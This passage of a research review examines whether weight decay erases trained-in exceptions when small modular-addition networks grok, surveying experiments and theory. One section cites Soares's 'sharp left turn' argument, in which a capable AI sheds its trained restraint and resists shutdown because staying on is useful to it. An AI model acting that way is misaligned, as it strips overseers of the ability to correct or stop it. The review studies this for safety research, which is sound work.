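# Whether weight decay erases memorized exceptions when a network groks

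## Grokking, modular addition and the question about exceptions

Grokking is a pattern in neural network training in which a network fits its training examples early, does no better than chance on other examples, and then, often after many times more training, begins to get those right too. Researchers study it mostly in very small networks that learn modular arithmetic, because every correct answer follows from a formula and the trained network is simple enough to analyze. On the usual account, the network first memorizes its training examples, then forms a general algorithm alongside the memorized answers, and finally loses the memorized answers. A training rule called weight decay removes them by continually shrinking every weight that the task no longer needs.

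In those experiments, every training example is a correct sum, so the memorized answers agree with the general algorithm and the network loses nothing of value when it loses them. But someone could deliberately add training examples that contradict the algorithm, for instance to stop the network from ever giving a certain answer. The network can fit those examples only by storing something in addition to the algorithm. Weight decay tends to remove such additions, so it might remove these exceptions too. No published study seems to have trained a deliberate restriction into a network of this kind and followed it through the late phase of grokking, so any answer has to be inferred from theory, experiments with wrong labels, and measurements of where networks store what they memorize.

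### The task

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers a and b, each between 0 and p − 1 for some chosen number p, and keeping the remainder after division by p. Clocks do this with p = 12, so five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. Much of the literature uses p = 113, following *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out in detail what a trained network computes.

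With p = 113 there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained on a random 30% of them, about 3,830, and tested on the remaining 8,900 or so. Their network was a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with one layer and 512 neurons in its main processing block. It takes in a, b and an equals sign and returns a score, or logit, for each of the 113 possible answers. The answer with the highest score counts as the network's answer. Random guessing would be right once in 113 tries on average.

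The sums are simple, but the network receives each number as a bare symbol, with nothing to mark 7 as the neighbour of 8. It can get every training pair right by storing a lookup table with an entry for each one, but that table is useless for the other 8,900 pairs. Alternatively, it can recover the circular order of the numbers and compute with it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares the sizes of the two solutions, p² table entries against one shared operation. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) show how small the shared operation can be in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*. After they laid the numbers out on a circle in advance, a network with five neurons and 20 parameters solved addition modulo 67, a task whose full table has 4,489 entries.

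### Late generalization

The name comes from *Grokking* (2022), in which Power, Burda and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers to fill in the missing entries of operation tables. Their best-known run is division modulo 97 with half the table as training data. Accuracy on the training half came close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up.

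The delay depends on how much data the network gets. For one of their tables, the composition of permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that near a training share of 25 to 30%, removing one more percentage point of data raised the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%. With larger training sets, the two accuracy curves rose roughly together. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) therefore trains on only 20% of the table for addition modulo 97, which is 1,882 pairs. But the threshold isn't universal. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports memorization followed by generalization with 75% of the pairs in the training set and strong weight decay.

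Weight decay was the most effective aid to generalization that Power and colleagues tried. Compared with most of the other methods, it more than halved the number of examples needed. Yet their well-known division run used no weight decay. Nanda and colleagues found that their own networks never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularization (any device that discourages overfitting). *When Data Falls Short* (2025) disputes that decay is necessary, reporting late generalization on modular arithmetic with no decay and with weights that grow throughout training. The set-ups differ enough that both findings can be true. Weight decay can't erase memorized exceptions in a network trained without it, so the question concerns only runs that use it, and the strength and form of the decay matter.

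### Weight decay and its two forms

The weights of a network are the numbers by which it multiplies and combines its inputs. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, a measure of how far the network's answers lie from the required ones. The gradient gives, for each weight, the direction and steepness in which the loss changes, and the plainest training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), moves every weight a small step against it. Weight decay adds a steady shrinkage. In the form given by Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, one step is

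θ(new) = (1 − λ) · θ(old) − α · ∇f

where θ stands for the weights, ∇f for the gradient of the loss, α for the learning rate and λ for the strength of the decay. The first term takes the same fraction off every weight. The second puts back whatever the loss supports.

At each step, *AdamW* in PyTorch, the library that Nanda and colleagues used, multiplies every weight by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the weight decay. They set the learning rate to 0.001 and the decay to 1, so each step multiplied every weight by 0.999. At that rate, a weight that the loss does not help maintain halves every 693 steps, and only about one part in 22,000 of it remains after 10,000 steps. With PyTorch's default decay of 0.01 and the same learning rate, halving takes about 69,000 steps. A network "trained with weight decay" may therefore lose its unsupported weights almost at once on the timescale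 of grokking, or those weights may barely change.

Too much decay can also make a network lose training examples it had already fit. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) sorts 7,560 runs on addition modulo 23, over a grid of learning rates and decay strengths, into four outcomes: memorization without generalization, grokking, failure to fit the training data, and "forgetting", in which training accuracy rises above 90% and later falls back below it. The paper's sample run for forgetting has about ten times the decay of its sample run for grokking, at a somewhat lower learning rate. Every label in that experiment was a correct sum, so decay can erase even examples that agree with the rule, and there is no particular reason to expect exceptions to survive it.

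The other way to shrink weights is to add a penalty to the loss, proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The penalty's gradient is proportional to the weights, and Loshchilov and Hutter prove that under plain SGD the two methods therefore take identical steps when their coefficients match. So many people and software libraries call both methods weight decay.

Adding a penalty to the loss and decaying the weights directly have different effects under Adam, the optimizer used in most grokking experiments. Adam divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, so weights with small gradients and weights with large ones move at similar speeds. A penalty in the loss goes through this division too, so it shrinks weights with large gradients much less than weights with small ones. AdamW, proposed by Loshchilov and Hutter, keeps the decay out of the division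 ("decoupled" decay), so the decay shrinks every weight by the same fraction per step.

In the extreme case, the gradient of the original loss with respect to a weight has vanished. AdamW then shrinks the weight exponentially, at a rate set by the decay setting. Under Adam with a penalty, only the penalty's gradient remains, and Adam cancels its size by dividing it by a running average of recent gradient magnitudes. The weight then moves toward zero at a speed set by the learning rate, almost regardless of the penalty's strength.

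Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, measured the effect of this on addition modulo 31. With the penalty form under Adam, about 84 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer ended up nearly unused, with outgoing weights below a tenth of the layer's average. A neuron stayed in use when its gradient was large relative to the decay term in its own update. When they rescaled the decay for each neuron accordingly, practically the whole layer stayed in use, and the network learned the same algorithm. They trained only on correct sums, so applying the result to exceptions is a guess. A neuron that served only one exception would get its gradient from that example alone, so the penalty form would probably be more likely than AdamW to leave it nearly unused. That possibility is a reason to check which form of decay each one used before comparing experiments.

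### The Fourier circuit

Nanda and colleagues found that their networks do modular addition by rotation. If the numbers 0 to p − 1 are placed around a circle, adding b to a means turning from a's position by b's angle. The network uses several such circles, which differ in how many times the numbers wind around before returning to the start. This winding number k is the circle's frequency, and it sets the angle between consecutive numbers, w = 2πk/p. A trained network uses only a few frequencies, called its key frequencies. In the main network they analysed, these were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The computation has three steps.

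1. The embedding, the table that turns each input symbol into a list of numbers, represents a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b as cos(wb) and sin(wb), for each key frequency.
2. The middle of the network multiplies these and combines the products:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)
3. The output weights give each candidate answer c the score
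   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)
   and add these scores up over the key frequencies.

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens exactly when c equals a + b up to a multiple of p. The network doesn't perform division or take a remainder as separate operations, because adding a full turn to an angle leaves its cosine unchanged.

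Take p = 5, a = 2 and b = 4, where the sum is 6 and the answer 1. At frequency 1 the numbers sit 72 degrees apart. So 2 lies at 144 degrees, with cosine −0.81 and sine 0.59, and 4 lies at 288 degrees, with cosine 0.31 and sine −0.95. The first identity gives (−0.81)(0.31) − (0.59)(−0.95) = 0.31. The second gives (0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) = 0.95. These are the cosine and sine of 72 degrees, the position of the number 1. Scoring all five candidates, and then doing the same at frequency 2, where the numbers sit 144 degrees apart, produces this table:

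| Candidate answer c | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

One frequency already gives the right answer the highest score, but 0 and 2 score fairly close to it. The second frequency ranks the wrong answers differently, so their scores cancel out and only the right answer scores high.

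At p = 113, the network needs several frequencies. On a single circle of 113 points, the correct answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998, so the weights would have to be enormous to separate them. With the five key frequencies from Nanda and colleagues added at equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

The description fits the real network closely. A weighted sum of the five cosine waves accounts for 95% of the variance in its scores, and for 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explains more than 85% of what the neuron does. Sager and colleagues trained networks with a range of optimizers and found the same periodic computation in every one that grokked.

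### Exceptions and constraints

The rule label of a pair (a, b) is the answer that the general rule gives, (a + b) mod p. A memorized exception is a training example whose required answer differs from its rule label. Suppose the training data in the toy case above include the example "2 and 4 make 3". The circuit's scores depend only on the sum of a and b, so the circuit alone must treat all five pairs whose sum is 1 mod 5 the same way: (2,4), (4,2), (3,3), (0,1) and (1,0). To answer 3 for (2,4), the network needs another component that recognizes this pair, closes the gap of 2.5 between the scores for answers 1 and 3, and leaves the other 24 pairs unchanged. Weight decay acts on that component as it does on any other weights. If the component becomes too weak, the answer for (2,4) changes from 3 back to 1. This is called a reversion, which means that the network gives the rule label for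 an example that it was trained to answer differently.

When the training data include exceptions, the loss gradient counteracts weight decay on the memorized answers, which doesn't happen when the data contain only correct sums. Once the network has learned the circuit for modular addition, it no longer needs the lookup-table entries for ordinary examples, so the loss does nothing to preserve them. But the circuit gives the wrong answer for an exception. If weight decay weakens the extra component that corrects this answer, the loss on that example rises and the gradient strengthens the component again.

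The closest published experiments use label noise. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) take addition modulo 113 and give a randomly chosen share of the training pairs wrong answers, each drawn uniformly from the other 112. These are true memorized exceptions, but they have no pattern and are often very numerous, up to 80% of the training set. Someone who wanted to restrict a network would presumably use few exceptions and choose them for a purpose.

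A constraint here is a limit on behaviour that is trained in through exceptions, such as "never answer 0". With p = 113, every a has exactly one partner b that makes the sum 0, so there are 113 such pairs. A 30% training set contains about 34 of them. The trainer gives those 34 another answer and leaves the remaining 79 in the test set.

The choice of replacement answers for the 34 exceptions matters. If each gets its own arbitrary answer, the network has to store 34 separate facts. If all of them get the answer 1, the network might instead learn a rule, "when the sum is 0, answer 1". Power and colleagues' results give some reason to expect this, because their network generalized on a table that used division when y was odd and subtraction when y was even. Banning a single answer may require storing even less. Liu and Lu's network has an adjustable offset on the score of each answer, and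 lowering the offset for 0 would suppress that answer for every pair, including pairs outside the training data. So "a constraint" can mean anything from 34 stored facts to one changed number, and weight decay may not affect them all in the same way.

### What "erased" could mean

The claim that training erased a constraint could mean any of three things, and an experiment can confirm one while refuting another.

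In the simplest case, the trained examples revert. The network once gave the new labels for the 34 relabelled pairs and now answers 0. One can check for this by running the network on those pairs at intervals during training and counting how many it answers with 0. If the count stays at zero, the constraint still holds on the pairs used to teach it, whatever has happened on other pairs.

A stronger claim is that the stored trace has disappeared, so that nothing in the weights distinguishes the 34 pairs any longer. The network's answers cannot establish this, because the weights can hold information that the answers don't show. Liu and Lu trained with 80% wrong labels, and the memorized noise badly corrupted the raw output. When they kept only the dominant frequency of each neuron, accuracy on unseen pairs became nearly perfect, which showed that the weights had contained the rule as well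 as the memorized answers. The reverse is at least conceivable. A network might answer by the rule while remnants of the exceptions persist in its weights, too weak to change its answers. It would then have reverted to the rule without forgetting the exceptions, and a little retraining might bring them back.

The remaining possibility is that the constraint never extended to untrained inputs, in which case nothing was erased, although grokking can make it look as if something was. Before grokking, the network cannot add the 79 left-out pairs. Its answers there are close to arbitrary, and it seldom answers 0 because no training example had that answer. A test for "never answer 0" would therefore find the constraint respected almost everywhere, but on the 79 pairs this is only because the network cannot yet add them. If the algorithm it learns during grokking covers those pairs as well, the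 network starts to answer 0 on them and the constraint seems to break, even though the 34 trained exceptions may all still be in place.

### Why the question comes up

The question about exceptions comes from the debate about the safety of advanced AI. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares argued that a system's capabilities generalize better than its alignment, meaning the properties that keep it directed at its makers' goals and willing to accept correction. He imagines developers who train a system in many simulated environments, teach it to let operators shut it down and to avoid drastic side effects, and find that all of this works. At some point the system's skills begin to carry over to domains far beyond its training, an event he calls the "sharp left turn", but the restraint it was taught does not. He argues that a system can learn the same lessons about how to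 think effectively from many different tasks, whereas nothing comparable pulls it towards the particular limits its makers had in mind. He likens those limits to old arithmetic errors that "get steamrolled by the development of arithmetic", a comparison that is almost literally the case of modular addition.

His position is contested. A later review of the debate, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy or supervision the AI has. Its author still ends up mostly pessimistic.

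A small network that groks is only a partial model of Soares's story. It can test whether learning a general solution is enough, by itself and under weight decay, to dislodge trained-in behaviour that contradicts that solution. The network acquires a general skill rather suddenly, as in the story, and researchers can train a restriction into it beforehand. But in Soares's argument the restraint fails because a capable system has reasons of its own to get around it, such as the usefulness of not being shut down, and it fails in situations that training never covered. A network that adds numbers has no such reasons, and if its exceptions stay in the training data, the loss continues to penalize errors on them at every step.

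## What cleanup removes when the data contain no exceptions

The belief that weight decay removes memorized answers comes mostly from Nanda and colleagues, who trained a network on modular addition for 40,000 epochs. Each epoch was one pass through the training data and one update of the weights, because they fed in all the training pairs at once. The network reached almost full accuracy on the test pairs after about 10,000 epochs.

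Accuracy alone can't show when the memorized answers disappear. Training accuracy stays at 100% whether the answers come from memory or from the Fourier circuit. Test accuracy stays low until the circuit works and the leftover memories no longer interfere with it. So Nanda and colleagues split the network's scores into the circuit's part and the rest, and tracked the loss of each.

### Restricted and excluded loss

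For each candidate answer, the network assigns a score to every pair (a, b), which makes a table of 113 × 113 numbers. A Fourier transform rewrites that table as a sum of 12,769 waves across a and b, much as one can rewrite a sound as a sum of pure tones. The circuit needs only 20 of these waves, four products of sines and cosines for each of its five key frequencies.

Restricted loss is the loss after deleting every wave except those 20 and a constant. It measures how well the circuit would do on its own. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs alone after deleting only the key frequencies. If the network still gets those pairs right, it must have memorized them.

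The split works only if memorized answers are spread over many waves, not just the circuit's few. This is plausible if the memory of a pair raises one answer's score at that pair and nowhere else. The 20 circuit waves then contain 20/12,769 of that spike's energy, about 0.16%, so deleting them leaves the memory practically intact. Real memories may be less isolated. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) adapted both measures to other tasks and acknowledged the assumption that memorization does not favor any part of the network's activity.

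### The three phases

Nanda and colleagues used these curves to divide the training of their main network into phases.

| Measure | Memorization (epochs 0 to 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls | flat | ends lower |
| Test loss | high | high | drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
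| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |

The sum of the squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and steeply during cleanup, so they attribute both phases partly to weight decay.

Excluded loss is the most relevant measure of forgetting here. It rises during circuit formation, while the network still fails on test pairs, and levels off once cleanup starts. By this measure, memorization had mostly stopped supporting the network's answers on training pairs before cleanup began. Cleanup probably removed a remnant of memorization that was too weak to answer the training pairs by itself but strong enough to spoil the answers on test pairs. Consistent with this, the key frequencies alone were more accurate than the network's full output for part of training. Anyone who waits for test accuracy to jump before checking on a memorized exception may therefore be thousands of epochs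 late.

Some residue remained even at the end. Deleting everything except the key frequencies cut the final test loss by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. The improvement is tiny in absolute terms, but it means the residue did slight harm. In four more networks with different random starting weights, the same deletion cut the loss by 70 to 74%. When Nanda and colleagues instead deleted the key frequencies from those four, the loss rose to between 6.5 and 11. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, so guessing evenly among 113 answers would give a loss of only 4.73.

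### How much of this is due to weight decay

In the run without weight decay, which never grokked, excluded loss never rose, so the memorized answers stayed. Nanda and colleagues conclude from the same curve that no circuit formed in that run, and without a circuit the network could produce the training answers only from memory. Since the run lacked both weight decay and another source of answers, we can't tell from it which of the two the forgetting depends on.

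The dropout runs by Nanda and colleagues separate learning the rule from cleanup somewhat better. Dropout switches off random neurons during training and was the only replacement for weight decay that produced grokking in their tests. All three networks with a dropout rate of 0.5 generalized, but their input tables remained cluttered. On a scale where 0 means the weights are spread evenly over all frequencies and values near 1 mean they are concentrated in a few, these tables scored 0.20 to 0.26. The tables of networks with weight decay scored 0.55 to 0.80. So a network can learn the rule without the cleanup that weight decay brings. Nanda and colleagues suggest that dropout networks need redundancy or had not trained long enough. They did not establish that the clutter consisted of memorized answers.

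Networks grokked sooner with stronger weight decay, taking from about 3,000 to 20,000 epochs at settings between 0.3 and 3. With a smaller modulus, 53, they never generalized at the usual setting of 1, but they did at 5. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the lookup table for 53 × 53 pairs is so much smaller that only aggressive decay favours the circuit over it. If they are right, decay puts less pressure on a small set of memories than on a large one, so a constraint made of a few dozen exceptions would be more likely to survive.

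### Replication on other groups

Chughtai and colleagues studied group composition because modular addition might have been a special case, since sines and cosines suit it so well. A group is a set of reversible operations in which any two combine into another operation in the set. Their main example is the 120 ways of reordering five objects. The network receives two reorderings and must output the single reordering that has the same effect as the two combined. It represents each reordering as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and gives the highest score to the answer that matches the product. With rotation matrices, this procedure becomes the Fourier circuit.

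They trained a network with 128 hidden neurons on 40% of the 14,400 pairs for 250,000 epochs, with the same optimizer, learning rate and weight decay as Nanda and colleagues. Because waves in a and b mean little for reorderings, they redefined restricted loss to keep only the 17 dimensions of hidden-layer activity that carry the matrix product, and excluded loss to remove those dimensions. The same three phases appeared on a much longer timescale: memorization until epoch 2,000, circuit formation from 2,200 to 87,000, and cleanup from 87,000 to 120,000.

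They then repeated the analysis on seven groups and two architectures, with four networks for each combination. In all 14 combinations, the average excluded loss at the end of training was higher than the loss from uniform guessing. For the group that corresponds to addition modulo 113, it was 5.95 in the simpler architecture and 9.42 in the transformer, against 4.73 for guessing. So without the circuit's contribution, these networks no longer correctly answer the pairs they had memorized. A high loss doesn't rule out faint traces of memorization, because a few confidently wrong scores can hide a weak tendency toward the right answer.

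Cleanup can also happen in stages. In one run on the reorderings, the network first grokked when it replaced memorization with an initial version of the algorithm. Its loss then stalled until about epoch 100,000, when the network learned another component. It then grokked a second time as cleanup continued.

Chughtai and colleagues explain the removal of memorization much as Nanda and colleagues do. The training loss never reaches exactly zero, so larger weights can always reduce it a little, but weight decay always penalizes them. The general circuit fits the training pairs as well as memorization does, but with smaller weights, so the balance between loss and decay shifts toward it (a later section discusses this idea as circuit efficiency).

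### Memories that agree with the rule

Every training pair in these runs carried its rule label, so once the circuit was in place, the network could lose the memorized answers without doing worse on the training set. The runs therefore don't show whether decay removes memorized answers because they are memorized and take up a lot of weight, or removes whatever is no longer needed to keep the training loss low. Both explanations predict the same curves when the data are clean, but they predict different results for exceptions, which are memorized and still needed.

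The final losses suggest that remembering an exception would lower the loss far more than remembering an ordinary pair. After training, the main network of Nanda and colleagues gives all the wrong answers together a probability of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ on a typical test pair, so remembering an ordinary pair can lower the loss on that pair by no more than this. Suppose that one training pair had an exception for its label, and that the network lost its memory of that pair but kept the circuit. The required answer would be one of those wrong answers, so the loss on that pair would be more than 15. Averaged over the roughly 3,830 training pairs, losing this one memory would raise the training loss to about 0.004, some 16,000 times the level for ordinary pairs.

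Other details in the same papers favour the second claim. In the reordering task, the main part of the general algorithm appeared only around epoch 50,000. Until then the network had to answer most of its training pairs from memory, although decay would have halved unsupported weights about 70 times in that period. Similarly, when Nanda and colleagues trained networks on only 10 or 20% of the pairs for addition modulo 113, the networks memorized those pairs and still had not generalized after 40,000 epochs. In these runs, decay did not erase memorized answers while the network had no other way to produce them.

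Chughtai and colleagues also saw networks trained with weight decay discard part of the rule itself, not something memorized. Some of their narrower networks learned early to tell whether a reordering takes an even or an odd number of swaps, which is correct general information that narrows down the answer. Late in training, these networks sometimes dropped this component to make room for a more powerful one.

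None of this proves that an exception would survive. The memory of an exception has to outweigh the circuit's high score for the rule label, which the memory of an ordinary pair never has to do. That presumably takes more weight than memorizing the same pair in a network without a circuit. Restricted-loss results also don't carry over to networks with exceptions. Deleting everything but the key frequencies improves a network trained on clean data, but it would make a network with exceptions output the rule label for each of them.

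### Doubts about the cleanup account

Nanda and Lieberum first presented the work in a 2022 forum post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, where a reader questioned the middle phase. The reader argued that strengthening the circuit while it is still weak adds weight, which decay opposes. Weakening the memories could offset the added weight, but the loss should then rise because the circuit can't yet replace them. Nanda answered that the network does seem to trade memories for the circuit gradually, which surprised him too. He pointed out that the damage from removing part of the circuit rises smoothly during training. He hypothesized that the memory weights shrink at the same time, but said he had not investigated enough to be confident in this.

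Another commenter on the post built a toy model with 101 weights. In its memorizing solution, 100 weights equal 1, one for each training example, and in its general solution a single weight equals 1. Any mixture of the two fits the data if the shares add up to 1. The mixture with the smallest sum of squares still contains 1/101 of the memorizing solution, so even ideal shrinkage doesn't remove it completely. The commenter first argued that AdamW would reach this mixture late, much as in grokking, but withdrew the argument in January 2023. Because AdamW rescales gradients, it treats all 101 weights alike when decay is weak and training is full-batch, so the memorizing share stays near one half. The toy model is a counterexample to the idea that decay always deletes a redundant memorizing solution when one with a smaller sum of squares exists, but it doesn't overturn the measurements of Nanda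 and colleagues, whose networks were not linear and had strong decay.

Researchers also disagree about whether a network can lose memorized answers one by one, as separate things. In the forum dialogue *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, Kaarel and Dmitry discuss memorization as a collection of small circuits. Dmitry thinks each takes roughly one weight to learn. Kaarel finds it unclear how several circuits can coexist in one network and contribute to its scores independently. In a comment on the 2022 post, Nanda guessed that memorization "isn't really a discrete thing" and that the network fits one messy curve to all the training data, but he had not properly tested this.

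If each memory has its own small circuit, weight decay can remove thousands of ordinary memories and leave the 34 exceptions of a constraint intact. If all memories share one curve, removing the ordinary ones also disturbs the exceptions, and the loss gradient has to rebuild them during cleanup. We can't use clean data to tell which account is right, because damage to ordinary memories goes unnoticed.

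Dmitry also objects to the claim that grokking on modular addition needs explicit regularization such as weight decay, which he calls a myth. In his experiments with Nina Rimsky, well-designed networks often generalized without it, and the learning rate and optimizer mattered more than he had expected. He favors the explanation that large, noisy steps push a network out of fragile memorizing solutions and leave it in more robust general ones. If so, noise could erase memorized exceptions even without weight decay.

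Kaarel replied that he and Dmitry were using the word "grokking" differently. Dmitry meant any sudden generalization, which in most of his networks came before training accuracy passed 50%. Such networks have little finished memorization to clean up. The noise explanation also fits Nanda and colleagues' main experiment poorly. They trained on the full data set at every step, which removes the randomness of small batches, and many of their one-layer networks grokked without the sudden instabilities that Dmitry's explanation relies on.

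Pearce and colleagues at Google PAIR observed weight decay removing memorization in a simpler task. They trained networks on strings of ones and zeros, using a rule that ignored some of the digits. Weights attached to the ignored digits could serve only memorization, and the networks generalized once weight decay had pruned the last of these weights. Here too, every label followed the rule.

### Information that changes form

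Excluded loss measures whether memories still produce answers, but a network might stop using information without losing it. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (Xu, 2026) examines this in two other tasks. In one, a transformer with about 150,000 parameters learns from 50 training sequences to report the nesting depth at each position in a string of brackets. In the other, a larger transformer translates commands such as "jump left twice" into actions.

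AdamW applies weight decay separately from the gradient, so Xu could measure how much each contributed to the updates. At every stage, Xu measured their shares of the movement along the direction in which the weights had moved most over the last five updates. Before grokking, the gradient supplied 97.6% of this movement on the bracket task and 88.7% on the command task. At grokking, its share fell to 5.3% and 0.2%, and decay supplied the rest, pushing in the same direction as the gradient. Late in training, the gradient's share was back at 87% on the bracket task but was still only about 2% on the command task.

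Xu then tested whether decay destroys information, using probes, which are small models that predict a quantity from a network's internal activity. A linear probe for nesting depth, which can only add up weighted activities, explained 98% of the variance at grokking and 86% late in training. A probe with one hidden layer of 64 units still explained 99%, so the network had kept the information in a form that a linear probe couldn't fully read.

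When Xu continued training a grokked network without weight decay, the linear probe's score recovered from 85% to 99%, while doubling the decay lowered it to 71%. Test accuracy hardly changed, ending at 97.3% without decay and 98.5% with doubled decay. On this task, then, decay kept changing how the network stored the information long after it had learned the algorithm, and the change was reversible.

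The network has to output nesting depth, so losing that information would raise the loss on every example, and its survival is not very surprising. Xu did not probe for memorized training examples, and the experiments include neither modular addition nor any exceptions. Xu puts modular arithmetic in a different class because, in companion work, the gradient keeps acting on the main direction after grokking. The result is most useful as a caution about method, since a network might still hold a reverted exception in another form even if a linear probe found no trace of it. Temporarily turning off weight decay would be one way to check.

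## Theory of weak weight decay: the training data still have to be fitted

Two mathematical papers from 2025 analyze a network that has already fit its training data, in the limit of extremely weak weight decay. In that limit, decay removes only what the network can lose while still fitting every training example. A network trained only on correct sums can lose its memorized answers once the Fourier circuit has formed, but a network can't lose a memorized exception that is still in its training data.

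### Fitting first, shrinking later

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, study gradient flow, an idealized form of training in which the steps are infinitely small and the weights move continuously. The weights w follow the equation

dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw

where F is the training loss and λ the strength of the decay. Time t corresponds to the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate.

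They prove that as λ approaches zero, the weights follow almost the same path over any fixed stretch of time as they would without decay, and settle at a minimum of the loss. In a network with more weights than it needs, many weight settings fit the data equally well and form a surface, usually of many dimensions. When the fit is exact, this surface belongs to the zero-loss manifold, the set of all weight settings that fit the training data exactly.

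The gradient of the loss is zero on that surface, so only the decay term moves the weights, and it moves them a noticeable distance over a time of order 1/λ. They stay very close to the surface because any step away from it raises the loss, and the gradient pushes them back. Only the part of the decay along the surface has a lasting effect, so the weights drift along the surface in the direction that reduces their sum of squares fastest.

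For linear regression, Boursier and colleagues show that the distance to the final value shrinks like e^(−(σ² + λ)t) in a direction that the data constrain with strength σ, while the weights shrink like e^(−λt) in a direction that the data leave free. With σ = 1 and λ = 0.001, the first process takes a few units of time and the second a few thousand.

They saw the same separation when they trained a model to complete a 20 × 20 table of numbers in which every row mixes the same three patterns. They gave the model half the entries. With λ = 0.001, it fit those entries by about time 1 but got the others wrong. The weights then slowly shrank, and by time 10,000 the model had recovered the whole table.

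The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The loss is smooth. This excludes networks with ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and have a kink there, though Boursier and colleagues observed the same two stages in a small ReLU network.
- Without decay, the weights stay bounded.
- The surface of solutions is smooth and contains only minima, and the loss rises at some minimum rate in every direction that leads off it.

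Even then, they prove only that the drift leads toward points where no small move along the surface reduces the sum of squares to first order. Such a point may not have the smallest sum of squares of all solutions. In the table example, the simplest solutions may lie where the surface is not smooth, and whether the drift converges to such points is an open problem. The theorem also covers only optimization, so it doesn't guarantee that smaller weights generalize better, although they often do.

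Experiments support the predicted timing. Since time is steps multiplied by learning rate, the number of steps the drift takes should be inversely proportional to the product of learning rate and weight decay. In the large grid of runs on addition modulo 23 in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, the step at which test accuracy first reached 10% followed this relation across the runs that grokked. A smaller grid of transformer runs showed the same scaling. The paper notes that linear models with fixed features also scale this way, so the timing is evidence of a slow drift but doesn't identify what the network learns during it.

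### Learning addition from a single sum

In *The Geometry of Grokking*, Musat (2025) proves a closely related result for networks trained on squared error and illustrates it with a two-weight model. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2. Every pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits this example, including (0, 2), which just doubles the second number. Only (1, 1) adds every pair of numbers correctly.

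Starting from (−1, 1), the model reached roughly (0, 2) within about ten steps. Over the next few hundred steps, weight decay moved it along the line of exact fits to roughly (1, 1), where the sum of squares is 2 instead of 4. With weaker decay, the model stayed closer to the line but took longer.

The argument also holds when the training label is wrong. If the one example had been 1 + 1 = 3, the same drift would have ended at (1.5, 1.5), and the model would still answer 3.

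Musat proves that the network stays close to an exact fit by considering the training loss plus the penalty λ‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖, the weight norm, is the square root of the sum of squared weights. Under gradient flow, this total never increases. At an exact fit the loss is zero, so the total equals the penalty at that moment, and the loss can never exceed that amount afterward.

This gives a simple condition, which Musat doesn't state, that guarantees exceptions stay memorized. Suppose the network should output 1 for the required answer and 0 for all others. To give the rule label for an exception, it must score that label at least as high as the required answer, so the squared error on that example is at least 0.5. If λ‖θ‖² is below 0.5 when the network first fits the data exactly, the exception can't revert to the rule label at any later time. For a weight norm of 40, this covers decay strengths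 up to about 0.0003. The condition applies to a loss summed over the examples. If the loss is an average, as is common, the limit is divided by the number of examples.

Musat also tested the theory on modular addition. In five small ReLU networks trained modulo 11, the actual weight changes agreed best with the predicted direction during grokking, though the test set had only seven pairs. A simulation modulo 37 is more informative. At every step, Musat recomputed the output layer so that the network fit the training pairs exactly, and changed the input layer only to reduce the total weight. Test accuracy stayed at chance for about 500 steps and became perfect after about 2,000, with the numbers arranged on circles as in the Fourier circuit. A network can therefore find the general algorithm while fitting the training data exactly throughout.

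Musat's formula for the output layer works for any training labels, so a simulation that included exceptions would fit them at every step too. But Musat used only correct sums, and it is unclear how many exceptions the network could fit and still form the circuit.

### An exception is one more condition to satisfy

If a trainer changes the label of one pair from 1 to 3, the zero-loss manifold moves. At every point on the new manifold, the network outputs 3 for that pair, so drift along the manifold can't erase the exception, however long training lasts. This holds only while the exception stays in the training data, because removing it also removes the requirement to output 3 (a later section covers that case).

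The drift can still change how the network stores the exception. A toy calculation, not taken from either paper, shows how. The model's prediction for training example i is w + mᵢ, where the shared weight w represents the general rule and mᵢ is the memory of that one example. Of the 99 training examples, 98 have a target of 1, and the exception has a target of 11. This is the 101-weight model from the forum discussion, with one fewer example and with one of the remaining examples made an exception.

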